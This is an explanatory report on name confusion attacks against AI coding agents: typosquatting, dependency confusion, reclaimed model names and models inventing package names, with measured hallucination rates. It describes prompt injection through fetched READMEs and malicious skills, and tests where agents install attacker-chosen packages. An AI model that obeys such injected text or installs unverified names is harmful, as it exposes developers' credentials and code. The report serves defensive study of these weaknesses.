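# Name confusion attacks against AI coding agents and tool-using models

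## How names lead agents to software, websites and tools

A name confusion attack gets a person or program to fetch or call an attacker's resource by making the resource's name pass for another's. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) dates such attacks on software registries to more than a decade before language models began to write code. For most of that time, the victim was a programmer who mistyped the name of some software or trusted a name that looked familiar. AI agents now write many of these names and act on them. A coding agent installs software, copies other people's code, opens web addresses and calls online services, and nearly all of these actions start from a short piece of text that identifies the resource. Whoever owns that resource decides what the agent receives.

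### Packages, repositories, skills and tools

A package is a bundle of software that other programs can reuse, such as code that draws charts. Developers publish packages on a registry, a public service that stores software or tools under names. PyPI is the main registry for Python, and the Python Packaging User Guide describes it as open to all Python developers. The JavaScript counterpart is npm. A package manager is a program that takes a package's name, finds the matching entry in a registry, and installs the package on a developer's computer, along with any other packages it depends on. Python's standard package manager is pip, and JavaScript's is also called npm.

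A repository stores a project's source code and history, usually on a hosting site such as GitHub. Its address there combines the owner's account name with the project's name. The account name works as a namespace, a prefix under which only its holder may publish, so different accounts can have projects with the same short name.

Agents have also brought new kinds of named things. Agent Skills documents an open format, first developed by Anthropic, in which a skill is a folder with a file of written instructions and sometimes scripts. An agent installs a skill to learn a task. ClawHub is a registry of skills for one agent application, OpenClaw. A tool is a function that a model can call, such as a database query or a weather lookup. Many tools reach agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agent applications to servers that offer tools. According to the Model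 Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), each tool has a name, a plain-language description and a specification of its inputs, and the model can choose which tool to call.

Web addresses rely on domain names, which anyone can register if nobody else holds them. Each of these resources needs a resolution step, which turns a name into one particular package, repository, address or tool. Name confusion attacks supply a wrong name to that step or exploit its rules.

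### From a request to running code

A language model only produces text. The program around it, called the agent application, lets it run commands and use tools. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The application sends the model a prompt containing the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model replies with either a final message or a request for a tool call, such as a command to run. If the model requests a command, the application runs it, appends the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back. This repeats, sometimes hundreds of times, until the model replies with a message for the user.

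Suppose a user asks a coding agent to add a chart to a report written in Python. The model writes code that relies on a charting package, along with a command to install `<chart-package>` (a placeholder, as are all names in angle brackets here). The name may come from the model's training or from a README, a project's introductory text file. The application passes the command to pip, which looks for a package of that name on PyPI. If there is none, the command fails and the error message goes back to the model, which may try something else. If there is one, pip downloads it, regardless of who published it. The model then receives a success message and continues with the chart.

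Code from the package may already have run by then. According to pip's *Secure installs*, a default installation involves running arbitrary code from the packages. Pip copies a ready-built Python package into place without running its code, but a source package has to be built on the user's machine, and the build runs code that the package's author controls. Veracode's *Python Package Installation Attacks* adds that, for older types of source package, even downloading the package with pip runs that code. Pip has an option to refuse source packages, but the user has to turn it on.

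Until 2026, the JavaScript package manager npm let every package run scripts during installation, including packages the user had never heard of that were installed only because another package needed them. Nesbitt (2026), in *npm's defaults are bad*, objected that very few packages need this privilege and pointed out that two rival package managers, pnpm and Bun, already withheld it. Version 12 of npm, which GitHub announced in July (*npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation*, 2026), runs such scripts only for packages that the project has explicitly allowed. The new default also covers the automatic compiling of native code, so a package cannot avoid this restriction by leaving out an explicit script (GitHub, *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12*, 2026). Older versions with the old defaults still run install scripts from every package.

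Blocking code at installation mostly delays the danger, because a package can also run code when a program imports it. An agent will usually import a package soon after installing it, if only to test its own work. A package can also install files that Python runs every time it starts, as the Python Developer Tooling Handbook's *Why Installing a Python Package Can Run Code* describes. In March 2026, a malicious release of the package litellm used this method to send cloud credentials to an attacker.

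### Where a person used to look

Developers who picked a package by hand had generally searched for it, read its page or heard of it from a colleague, so they had some idea of what the name should return. Nesbitt (2025), in *Slopsquatting meets dependency confusion*, argues that the whole system relied on this knowledge. A developer who types a package name is asserting that it is the one they want, but nobody makes that assertion when a model generates the name.

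Developers who typed install commands themselves might notice a misspelt name or a strange web address before pressing enter. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (Bagmar and Saraf, 2026) treats this as an accidental safeguard, which mattered because no mainstream package manager handles installation as a security decision. With an agent, the paper says, installation becomes a chain of delegations. The developer delegates to the agent, the agent takes an install command from the project's files, the package manager resolves the name, and the resulting code runs on the developer's machine. Even if the connection to the registry is secure, nobody along the chain checks the name or its source against what the developer intended.

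How much chance a user has to check a name before an agent acts on it depends on the application and its settings. Bagmar and Saraf tested four applications. Claude Code showed the user each command and waited for approval. Copilot CLI, Codex CLI and Cursor's command-line agent ran commands immediately because the researchers had started them with approval switched off. None of the four automatically looked up a package before installing it. For tools, the Model Context Protocol recommends that a person always be able to deny a tool call, but it leaves the interface design to each application.

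An approval window restores the pause, but only part of its usefulness. The person has to decide whether a plausible name is the right one without having chosen it or looked for it, often in the middle of a run of other commands.

### Four ways a name can mislead

The best-known trick is typosquatting, in which an attacker publishes a package whose name differs from that of a popular one by a letter or a hyphen, and waits for people to mistype or misread it. An agent can fall for it by copying a misspelt name from a document or by reproducing a common misspelling on its own.

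A correct name can also lead to the wrong place. Companies often keep private packages on an internal registry and configure their package managers to consult the public one as well. If an outsider publishes a public package under the same name as a private one, Nesbitt notes that some configurations prefer whichever copy has the higher version number. Dependency confusion is the attack of publishing a package so that the package manager chooses it over the private one. A prefix can also determine where a tool looks. According to OpenClaw's *ClawHub*, releases of the application up to October 2026 look for a plugin on ClawHub only if the user puts a certain prefix before its name, while a different prefix sends the same request to npm.

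In Python, the name used to install a package can differ from the name used to import it, and PyPI does not require them to match. For example, the image library Pillow is imported as `PIL`, the name of an older project. The Python Packaging User Guide's *Distribution package vs. import package* therefore warns against installing a package just because its name appears in a line of code, since the PyPI package with that name may be unrelated or malicious. An agent makes this mistake when it responds to a "module not found" error by installing a package with the missing module's name.

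Other names refer to nothing until somebody registers them. Language models produce text by predicting what is likely to come next, and a likely-sounding package name may not belong to any package. Most of the literature calls these names hallucinated, and the rates at which models produce them vary a good deal. Slopsquatting is the practice of registering package names that models invent. Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation suggested the word to Andrew Nesbitt in April 2025, and Nesbitt's post on Mastodon spread it. The word combines "AI slop" and "typosquatting" (Hillah, Richard and Hasnaoui, 2026, *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code*).

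A similar error can happen with repositories. A user who wants a program from GitHub tends to give only its everyday name, so the agent has to supply the owner. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026) describes how a model's wrong guess ends up in the command that copies the repository. The command then fetches whatever the holder of the guessed address has put there.

Finally, two resources can legitimately share a name. Tool names need to be unique only within a single MCP server, so two servers connected to the same application may both offer a tool called `search`. According to the protocol, applications should tell such tools apart, for example by putting a server identifier before the tool name, but the name a server gives itself may not be unique either. If the application fails to distinguish the two tools, a request meant for one server can reach the other.

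These categories overlap in practice. An invented name often resembles a real one. Nesbitt also raises the possibility that a model might invent a name that a company already uses for a private package, but knew of no documented case as of December 2025.

### What the attacker needs

For package names that models invent, Churilov adopts the threat model of *Package Hallucinations* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2025), in which the attacker is a member of the public with an account on PyPI or npm. Anyone with an email address can open an account, uploads are free, and neither registry reviews a newcomer's first package. The attacker does not break into the victim's computer, tamper with the model or have help inside the registry or the AI company. The victim's own agent connects the victim to the attacker's package, possibly months later and on a machine the attacker has never heard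 of.

The attacker needs a name that is unclaimed and that the registry's rules let an outsider register. The barrier differs by type of resource. Anyone with an old enough GitHub account can upload to ClawHub, and automated checks then examine what they publish. Tools are harder to reach, because an MCP server can compete for a name only after somebody has connected it to the agent application.

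Bagmar and Saraf study an attacker who gets altered setup instructions into a project's documentation. The attacker chooses the name or source in those instructions, so the attack doesn't depend on a model's mistake. The change is easy to overlook because the project's own code can stay harmless.

Once an attacker has registered the name, checking whether the package exists is no longer a useful test. Spracklen and colleagues call this an illusion of verification, because the lookup and installation both succeed even though the package contains malicious code. Signatures can establish who published a package, but they help only if someone knows who should have published it.

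The code then runs with whatever access the agent has, which on a developer's machine can include passwords, access keys and private source code. Some applications run commands in a sandbox, an environment that limits access to files and the network. Bolin notes that the sandbox in Codex covers only the application's own command tool, and that tools from MCP servers have to provide their own protection.

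### When the fetched file is only text

Opening a text file was traditionally safer than running an unknown program, but agents weaken that distinction because they add the file's contents to the model's prompt. In Bolin's example, the agent opens a README that begins with an install command, and that text goes into the same prompt as the user's request. The application labels the text as command output and assigns roles to other parts of the prompt to indicate how much weight they deserve. These labels guide the model but do not stop it from treating a sentence in the file as an instruction.

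In a prompt injection attack, an attacker hides instructions in content that an agent will read, and the agent follows them as if they came from the user. A name that resolves to the wrong repository can therefore do harm without delivering any program, as the attacker-written prompts in *Beware of Agentic Botnets* do. Bagmar and Saraf think the central weakness is that a model that refuses an openly malicious request may carry out the same action when it appears as a routine step in a project's documentation.

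Skills are written for agents to follow. An agent first loads only a skill's name and description. When a task seems to match, it reads the full instructions and follows them, running any bundled scripts they call for. *PhantomSkill* (2026) sorts an attacker's possible goals for a malicious skill into stealing credentials, running commands, manipulating the agent and destroying data. The skill can do any of these while still performing its advertised task.

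A text file has a disadvantage for the attacker because, unlike a program, it works only if the model complies, and models sometimes refuse or give a warning. But a model that complies can use every tool the application has given it, including the command line, and npm's new block on installation scripts doesn't stop commands that the agent itself decides to run.

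## Look-alike, internal and abandoned names

Security researchers studied misleading package names for years before AI agents could install packages. This work focused on people, who mistype names, misremember them and copy them from bad tutorials. Agents rarely make typos, but they do copy names, so how well the older findings apply to them depends on where the wrong names came from.

### An experiment with misspelt packages

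In 2016 Nikolai Tschacher, a student at the University of Hamburg, tested typosquatting on the public for his bachelor's thesis. *Typosquatting in package repositories* (Edge, 2016) reports that he uploaded some 200 packages to PyPI, npm and RubyGems, the registry for the Ruby language, under names that users might type by mistake. Help Net Security's *How programmers can be tricked into running bad code* gives the number of names as 214, of which an algorithm generated 166. During installation, each package ran a small program that sent basic information about the machine to Tschacher's server and warned the user that they had probably picked the wrong package.

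Over two phases lasting about two months in total, the packages reported back from more than 17,000 internet addresses. PyPI accounted for 15,221, RubyGems for 1,631 and npm for 525. About 43% of those who installed a package had administrator rights when they did, which would have given a real attacker full control of the machine. The number of addresses is only a rough count of victims, since several machines can share one. Edge also cautions that the differences between registries may reflect their popularity or their users' habits.

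The program also read the command history on Linux and other Unix machines to find other wrong names people had tried. PyPI's operators later asked Tschacher to drop this part. The histories contained names of modules that already come with Python, names of tools that are not Python packages, and shortened forms of real package names. People had typed these names on purpose, thinking they were correct. Tschacher used some of them in the second phase, and they worked well.

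About a tenth of the addresses he could trace to a hostname belonged to Amazon's cloud service. Install commands on rented servers often come from scripts, so some of these installations probably repeated a mistake in a script.

### What attackers change in a name

Neupane, Holmes and colleagues (2023) collected 1,232 attacks on npm, PyPI and RubyGems for *Beyond Typosquatting*. Security companies, advisory services, researchers or news outlets had documented these attacks since 2016 and described them as name confusion. Five team members sorted samples independently until their labels agreed closely, then divided up the rest, and the team ended up with 13 categories.

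| Category | How the attacker's name differs from the real one |
|---|---|
| Prefix or suffix added | Gains a term such as a language, a function or a version number |
| Reordering | Has the same parts in another order |
| Delimiter change | Gains, loses or swaps a hyphen, underscore or similar mark |
| Grammatical change | Uses a plural for a singular, or another form of a verb |
| Scope confusion | Folds the owner's prefix into a plain name, so that `@<owner>/<tool>` becomes `<owner>-<tool>` |
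| Semantic substitution | Replaces a word with one of the same meaning |
| Asemantic substitution | Replaces a word with a familiar one of different meaning |
| Sound-alike | Has a different spelling but the same pronunciation |
| Simplification | Loses a prefix or suffix |
| Alternate spelling | Follows another regional spelling, as with "colour" and "color" |
| Look-alike characters | Contains a character that resembles the original one |
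| One-character edit | Has one character added, dropped, replaced or swapped, and fits no category above |
| Familiar term | Borrows a well-known company or technology name without copying a particular package |

Only the one-character edit matches the usual idea of a typing error. The first eleven rows, which work through meaning or resemblance, make up 82% of the attacks. That share is high largely because of a single campaign against RubyGems, which produced 722 names by altering delimiters. Neupane and colleagues put the share without that campaign at 43%, but their totals imply about 56%. Of the 1,232 attacks, 82% is roughly 1,010, and subtracting 722 leaves 288 of the 510 other attacks. Either way, a large part of the remainder is scope confusion, including one campaign that imitated packages for Microsoft's Azure cloud.

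Seven campaigns account for 1,077 of the 1,232 attacks, so the catalogue shows the variety of tricks better than it shows how often independent attackers choose each one. It also does not show how many people any of the names fooled.

A similar name is weak evidence of malice. Some developers register a confusable name so that attackers can't, while others publish a copy of a package or choose a similar name by accident. Neupane and colleagues ran detection rules over 1.8 million npm names and found 360,333 pairs in which a little-used package resembled a popular one.

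### One name in two registries

Dependency confusion uses the exact name of an internal package instead of a look-alike, so nobody has to mistype anything. Security researcher Alex Birsan disclosed the technique in February 2021 after using it to get companies to run his code on their own systems, according to Packagist's *Preventing Dependency Confusion in PHP with Composer*. CPO Magazine's *Researcher Hacks 35 Major Companies In A Mock Supply Chain Attack* lists Apple, Microsoft, PayPal, Shopify, Netflix and Tesla among those he reached. Willison (2021), in *10th February 2021*, reports that Birsan earned over $130,000 in bug bounties.

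Whether an outsider's package can replace an internal one with the same name depends on how the package manager searches. Suppose a company keeps version 1.4 of `<billing-core>` on its internal registry, and an outsider publishes version 99.0 on PyPI. If the company adds its registry with pip's `--extra-index-url` option, pip searches both places without giving the internal registry priority. Willison notes that pip installs the highest version it finds, so it would install the outsider's package.

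The same rule also lets an attacker who controls the extra registry replace a well-known public package. The attacker offers a copy there under an inflated version number, and pip prefers it to the genuine one on PyPI. Bagmar and Saraf used this variant in their tests of coding agents.

In pip, the fix is `--index-url`, which replaces the default registry instead of adding to it. CNCF's *Repojacking exposed private repositories through supply-chain compromise* gives this as an example of a fix that most package managers allowed, though perhaps not all. The company's registry must then also supply public packages, which it can do by acting as a proxy that fetches approved ones. Other package managers let a project set the source for each name. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) describes npm's setting that ties a scope (an owner's prefix) to one registry, and the package source mappings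 in NuGet, the package manager for Microsoft's .NET.

*Cryptographic Registry Provenance* points out that all these measures configure the installer and leave the package unchanged. They protect only machines with the right settings. A new laptop, or a temporary environment that an agent creates for one task, starts with the defaults unless somebody copies the configuration to it.

Attackers still use dependency confusion. *Open Source, Open Threats?* (2025) reports that a manual check of some of the 525 scoped packages in its dataset confirmed several such attacks, including one aimed at the food delivery company Swiggy's internal software. A scope prefix therefore protects a private name only if the company has claimed that prefix publicly or tied it to its own registry.

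### Names that change hands

Some names are correct when a developer writes them down but become wrong later. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models, identifies each model by its owner's account name and the model's name, and programs fetch models by that pair. *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025), a report from Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, showed that Hugging Face made the names of deleted accounts available again. Anybody could then register the old account name, upload a model under the old model name, and receive the requests of every program that still used the pair.

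Whether users can notice the change depends on whether the owner transferred the model before the account disappeared. If the owner only deleted the account, requests fail until somebody claims the name, so users may notice. If the owner first transferred the model to another account, Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name to the new one, and users' programs keep working. When the old account later disappears and a stranger registers its name, the redirect stops and users get the stranger's model without any interruption.

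Saraf and Balassiano tested this on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, two cloud services that let customers deploy models from Hugging Face. Both catalogues still offered models whose owners had deleted their accounts. For each service, they took over one such name and uploaded a model containing code that connected back to their own server. Deploying the model gave them access to the environment that ran it, which on Google's service was a dedicated container with limited scope. They also found thousands of public code repositories that referred to models with reclaimable names, sometimes in default settings.

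After the researchers reported the problem in February 2025, Google began scanning its catalogue daily for models whose owners have gone and blocking their deployment. SecurityWeek's *AI Supply Chain Attack Method Demonstrated Against Google, Microsoft Products* reports that the researchers also notified Microsoft and Hugging Face, but mentions no change by either. In September 2025, after discussions with all three companies, Saraf and Balassiano wrote that the risk still existed. Google's scans protect its own customers, but not programs that fetch models directly from Hugging Face.

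Apps hosted on Hugging Face have a related weakness. *Your Space is My Zone* (2026) examines apps that other websites embed in their pages. If the owner deletes such an app, an attacker with a suitable account name may be able to take over its identifier. A hyphen in the identifier makes this possible. Of 938,602 apps, 439,887 had a hyphen in their identifiers, and for 438,967 of those at least one usable account name was unclaimed. These apps would be exposed only if deleted, but the study observed 5,069 deletions in 30 days. The monitoring took place in April and May 2025, before Unit 42 published its report, so it cannot show whether Hugging Face tightened its rules afterwards.

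GitHub also redirects visitors from a repository's old name after a rename. GitHub's *Renaming a repository* warns owners not to reuse the old name for a new project, because that ends the redirect. However, GitHub does not redirect calls to renamed actions, the reusable steps that projects include in automated builds. If an action's repository is renamed, a build that calls the old name stops with an error, which inconveniences developers but alerts them to the change.

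Saraf and Balassiano recommend pinning a model to one exact version by adding that version's identifier to the name, so that a replacement uploaded later under the same name will not match. They also suggest copying important models to trusted storage and searching code for names that others could reclaim. Pinning depends on whoever writes the code, and an agent that recalls a model's name from its training text may use the name of an owner who has since left.

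### Names that trade on AI tools

Protect AI's *Unveiling AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* describes how attackers use Hugging Face accounts whose names resemble or exactly match those of known organisations to make a compromised model appear to come from a reputable publisher. This tactic is close to the "familiar term" category in the catalogue by Neupane and colleagues. Comparing spellings does not help when the organisation has never registered the name, because there is no genuine account to compare it with.

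In October 2026, Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, removed a malicious extension for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, from its marketplace (Socket, *Cursor Removes Malicious Claude Code 2.1.313 Extension From Its Marketplace*, 2026). The extension used the tool's own name, so users could not have detected it by reading the name carefully. The incident shows that attackers target users of coding agents, but not how often they reach them through look-alike names.

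### When an agent runs the install command

Typosquatting has no equivalent of `--index-url`. In SLSA (2024), a framework for protecting software against tampering, the defence comes when a developer adds a package. The developer could see how many people use the package and confirm the choice, but SLSA expects time pressure, fatigue and misreading to undermine such checks. When an agent adds the package, the model makes that choice instead of the developer.

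Nesbitt (2025), in *Typosquatting in package managers*, attributes wrong package names to developers' typing errors, copied tutorials or language models. Agents should largely avoid typing errors. The July 2026 experiments by Bagmar and Saraf tested errors that agents pick up from project files. They asked nine combinations of four agent applications and seven models to set up a project whose files contained a wrong package name. Most of the name tests used ten packages with three runs each. A run counted as a failure once the agent issued the install command with the wrong name, even if it noticed the error afterwards, because the attacker's code could already have run.

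| Wrong name in the project's files | Runs in which the agent caught it, all nine combinations | Weakest combination |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious misspelling | 268 of 270 | 29 of 30 |
| Letters swapped in the project's package list | 270 of 270 | 30 of 30 |
| Hyphen or dot changed or left out | 217 of 270 | 2 of 30 |
| Wrong name with a persuasive explanation | 234 of 270 | 13 of 30 |
| Two files that disagree about the name | 90 of 90 | 10 of 10 |
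| List of 377 misspelt names | 44 of 90 | 0 of 10 |

Agents were good at spotting plain misspellings but much less reliable when the wrong name was a plausible alternative. Cursor's agent installed the name with the altered hyphen or dot in 28 of 30 runs, while OpenAI's Codex almost never did. Bagmar and Saraf think agents caught every swapped letter in package lists because installing from a list makes the agent read the names. The results for the 377-name list suggest that this effect fades as the list grows.

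The application mattered as well as the model. On the two kinds of wrong name that caused most failures, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 37 of 60 in Claude Code and 55 of 60 in Copilot CLI. Claude Code ran the install line from the README, while Copilot CLI first rewrote the project's package list, which may have given the model a chance to correct the name. In 68 of the 91 failed runs across the four main name tests, the agent flagged the problem only after installing the package.

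Bagmar and Saraf suspect that models recognise well-known misspellings because security advisories repeat them. If they are right, agents may be weaker on less familiar names. Small tests in other languages suggest this. Claude Opus 4.8 caught a misspelt npm package in every run, but Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 installed it without comment. All three corrected a misspelt Rust package, but Sonnet and GPT-5.5 did so only because the build failed, as nobody had registered the wrong name. If an attacker had registered it, the build failure would not have alerted them.

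All five combinations that used Claude Code or Copilot CLI caught the dependency confusion attack in ten runs out of ten, while the three Codex models and Cursor each caught it in two or fewer. Those successes seem to owe more to luck than to suspicion, because when these agents split the installation into separate commands, they did so to avoid version conflicts. The `--extra-index-url` option also looks routine, since Bagmar and Saraf found it in more than 5,500 README files on GitHub. In all their scenarios the attacker controlled the extra registry, so they did not test Birsan's original arrangement, in which the attacker puts a copy of an internal package on the public registry.

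They also did not give the same tasks to human developers, so their results cannot show whether agents are safer or more careless than people. Tschacher's figures do not provide a human error rate for comparison, because he counted installations of the wrong package without knowing how many people had typed the right one.

Agents will encounter inherited naming errors in real projects. For example, Python code imports the machine-learning library scikit-learn as `sklearn`, but the PyPI package called `sklearn` is a deprecated stub that tells users to install scikit-learn instead. Bagmar and Saraf report 1.7 million downloads of the stub in a month. They also found a package whose name swaps two letters of tqdm, a progress-bar library, in more than 960 project package lists, a rough count that includes copies of the same project. They saw an agent install that package unprompted.

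Models may also inherit errors from their training text. Churilov found that current models suggest at least 23 package names that once hosted malware, which the registries later removed. The models may have learned these names from pages that mentioned the packages, or invented them independently.

*Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (Singla, Çakar and colleagues, 2026) analysed 117,062 package changes that agents and people had proposed to real projects. Agents chose versions with known vulnerabilities in 2.46% of cases, compared with 1.64% for people. These rates do not cover look-alike names.

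## How often models invent package names

In the experiments by Bagmar and Saraf, coding agents picked up wrong package names from altered project files. A model can also produce a wrong name without an attacker, when it writes an install command or import statement for a package that nobody has published. Reported rates range from 2% of a model's answers to 63% of the packages it names. Differences between models and differences in what the researchers counted each explain much of that range.

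### Why models write names that do not exist

A language model predicts a package name one short chunk of text (a token) at a time, without checking the registry. It usually gets a name right if the name appears often in its training text. For a less common task, the training text contains few suitable packages but many names built in similar ways, so the most likely continuation can be a name that fits the pattern and looks as plausible as a real one but belongs to no package.

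Some of these errors come from chance, because models sometimes pick a less likely token, and do so more often at higher temperature settings. Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) found in *We Have a Package for You!* that OpenAI's models invented only slightly more names as the temperature rose from 0 to 1, but far more between 1 and 2. At 2, the maximum, 31.8% of the packages GPT-3.5 named did not exist, compared with 8.9% for GPT-4.

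But random sampling is not the main cause. When Spracklen and colleagues barred the models from choosing unlikely tokens, the rate rose slightly on average. Djire, Barr and colleagues (2026) went further in *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, making eight small models take the single most likely token every time. The average share of invented packages fell only from 29.7% to 25.6%, so a model's most likely tokens often spell an invented name.

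The subject of the request also affects how often models invent names. All 16 models that Spracklen and colleagues tested in Python invented more names for topics and packages that had become popular in 2023 than for older ones. Churilov put the same prompts to models from 2025 and 2026, and the 2023 topics still produced more invented names. On questions from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, the rates were 3.10% for the 2023 set and 2.28% for the older one. Since 2023 is no longer recent for these models, the difference probably isn't because they finished training before much had been written about the newer packages. Perhaps people have written less about these topics overall.

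Spracklen and colleagues also suspected that models were remembering packages that had since been removed. They listed 12,871 packages no longer on PyPI and found only 133 of them among 76,489 distinct invented Python names. The 23 names with a malware history that Churilov found are examples of remembered packages, but they are a small part of the total.

### What invented names look like

Some invented names combine two real ones. The Taiwanese article *幽靈依賴* ("Phantom Dependencies"; 張, 2026) gives the example of `react-codeshift`, which blends the names of two JavaScript tools, `react-codemod` and `jscodeshift`. Coding agents repeatedly wrote this name when no such package existed, and a security researcher later registered it.

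Models also use import names as install names. The image library OpenCV, for example, is imported as `cv2` but installed as `opencv-python`, and a model whose training data contains the import line thousands of times may put `cv2` in the install command. *Slopsquatting* (Schipper, 2026) describes a model that recommends `tabula` for extracting tables from PDF files. The user needs `tabula-py`, while `tabula` formats plain-text tables and was last released in 2012.

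Models also extend naming conventions too far. Code written for Ember, a JavaScript framework, imports modules such as `@ember/service`. Ember ships these modules inside its main package, but Churilov found that models treat them as packages to install. Churilov also reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 loaded a package called `@opentelemetry/auto`. OpenTelemetry, a software monitoring project, owns that prefix and has published 170 packages under it, but not that one. Only the owners of these prefixes can publish under them, so printing the two names here is harmless.

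An invented name can belong to a real package in another language. Of the invented Python names that Spracklen and colleagues collected, 8.7% were JavaScript packages on npm, and less than 1% matched packages in the registries for eight other languages combined.

Spracklen and colleagues counted the single-character changes separating each invented Python name from the closest real one. Only 13.4% of the names were one or two changes away, while 48.6% needed six or more. A tool that looks for misspellings of popular packages would miss most of the invented names.

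### Two ways to count

Researchers use two main rates:

- The reference rate is the number of invented package references divided by the number of all package references.
- The answer rate is the number of answers with at least one invented reference divided by the number of all answers.

The reference rate shows how far to trust a package name that a model has written, while the answer rate shows how often a user who asks for code will get an invented name. Churilov reports both rates for five models. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini had the highest reference rate, at 5.02%, but the lowest answer rate, at 2.15%.

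Refusals explain most of this reversal. GPT-5.4-mini refused 31.51% of the prompts, more than any other model. A refusal contains no package names, so it does not affect the reference rate, but it still counts as an answer and lowers the answer rate. Without refusals, GPT-5.4-mini's answer rate is about 3.1%, in the middle of the five models. Churilov counts empty replies and the reply "none" as refusals, so the model did not necessarily object to all the prompts it is recorded as refusing.

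Even without refusals, the answer rate would usually be the lower of the two, because many answers name no package. GPT-5.4-mini named about one package for every two prompts.

The measured rate of invented names can vary widely depending on how it is calculated. Djire and colleagues asked small models to recommend packages and compared the reference rate with the average share of invented names per prompt. For a version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), the reference rate was 47.9% and the average per prompt was 30.0%. The reference rate was higher because prompts that drew long lists also drew more invented names.

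### The 2024 baseline

Most later researchers compare their work with the study that Spracklen and colleagues presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2025. Spracklen's team tested 16 models, 14 in both Python and JavaScript and two in Python only. Each of the 30 tests used 19,200 prompts, for a total of 576,000 code samples. Half the prompts were questions from Stack Overflow, and the other half were tasks that a language model had written from the descriptions of popular packages.

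Import statements do not reliably show which packages code needs, so Spracklen and colleagues collected package names in three ways. They took names from install commands, which appeared in only 7% of the output, showed each model its own code and asked which packages the code required, and repeated the original question and asked which packages would help. They counted any name missing from the PyPI and npm lists of 10 January 2024 as invented.

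The models named 2.23 million packages, of which 440,445, or 19.7%, did not exist. The average rate of invented names was 5.2% for the three commercial models, all from OpenAI, and 21.7% for the openly downloadable ones. Meta's CodeLlama 7B, the worst performer, invented 26.1% of its Python packages and 35.7% of its JavaScript packages. Overall, the models invented more names for JavaScript than for Python.

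Spracklen and colleagues then tested whether models repeat the names they invent. They reran 500 prompts that had produced an invented name, ten times each. The name reappeared in all ten reruns in 43% of cases and in none of them in 39%. Repetition matters because an attacker gains little from registering a name that a model writes only once. The experiment covered four models and only Python. Because every prompt had already produced an invented name, the 43% describes how persistent such names are once they have appeared.

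The 16 models mostly invented different names, even though they included several versions from the same families. Of the distinct invented names, 81% appeared in only one model's output.

These figures are probably too high. Djire and colleagues point out that Python comes with modules such as `os` and `json` that are not on PyPI, so a count that only checks the registry treats them as invented. In their tests, this mistake added between 2.8 and 9.4 percentage points to the Python rate, depending on how the models generated their answers. They argue that earlier evaluations had the same flaw. It would matter most where a study asks models to list packages, as Spracklen and colleagues did.

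### The same prompts on newer models

Churilov repeated the experiment in April 2026 with five models from four companies. Each model received 39,969 of the original prompts once. Five answers are missing, which leaves 199,840. In the fourth version of the paper, from November 2026, Churilov checked the names against the live registries and replaced all earlier figures.

| Model | Reference rate | Answer rate | Reference rate, Python | Reference rate, JavaScript | Refusals |
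|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% | 4.38% | 2.04% | 1.27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% | 5.13% | 1.67% | 18.77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% | 5.64% | 2.74% | 8.11% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% | 5.51% | 2.93% | 1.97% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% | 5.95% | 2.67% | 31.51% |

Churilov concludes that these models are at the level of the best commercial models of 2024, but the comparison is loose. The older study's lowest rate, 3.59% for GPT-4 Turbo, covers only Python, and the rate for both languages together is about 3.8%. The two studies used the same prompts, but Churilov took package names from install commands and import statements and did not ask the models for lists, so the studies count different things.

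The gap between commercial and open models seems to have closed, since the open model DeepSeek V3.2 invents package names at a rate within the range of the commercial models. However, DeepSeek V3.2 has 671 billion parameters, far more than the open models in the older study, which suggests that size matters more than whether a company publishes its model.

Two patterns have reversed since 2024. Every model now invents package names more often for Python than for JavaScript, by 2.34 to 3.47 percentage points. Churilov suggests that Python's mix of naming styles gives a model more ways to form a plausible but wrong name. Questions from Stack Overflow also led to lower rates than machine-written tasks for all five models Churilov tested, whereas they led to higher rates in 29 of the 30 tests by Spracklen and colleagues. The change in counting may have contributed to both reversals.

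The prompts may also have been in the newer models' training data, since Spracklen and colleagues released them publicly in January 2025 and the Stack Overflow questions are even older. If so, the measured rates are too low. Churilov did not write new prompts to test this. Churilov also collected only one answer per prompt, so the study cannot show whether the 2026 models repeat their invented names as often as the 2024 models did.

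Claude Haiku 4.5 invented fewer package names than the larger Claude Sonnet 4.6, although larger models usually do better. Earlier versions of the paper attributed this partly to Haiku's use of extended thinking, in which a model reasons at length before answering. Churilov withdrew that explanation after finding that neither model had used extended thinking.

### Names that every model invents

The five models had 104 invented names in common, 88 for PyPI and 16 for npm. These are under 5% of the 2,282 distinct invented names in the study, but they account for 2,699 of the 6,363 invented references, or 42%. An attacker who registered one of them could reach users of all five models. The registries' rules determine how many of the names an outsider could register.

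Churilov offers two explanations for the overlap. AI companies train on similar public text, so if many tutorials call a package by an informal name or its import name, every model learns the same mistake. Models may also extend naming conventions in the same way, as with the Ember modules. Neither cause is specific to one company, so retraining one company's model does not stop the others from inventing the same name.

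DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini shared 344 of the 1,005 package names that either one invented, or about 34%, compared with 22% for the average pair of models. Churilov could not tell whether the first two models had learned from the same sources or had arrived at the same names independently.

Of the 104 shared names, 54 are one character away from a registered package. These could be misspellings, but a short name can also be that close to a registered one by chance, because PyPI holds about 857,000 names and npm about 4.2 million. Churilov dropped a test that allowed a difference of two characters as uninformative, because it would match 81 of the 104 names.

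### Why the first figures were wrong

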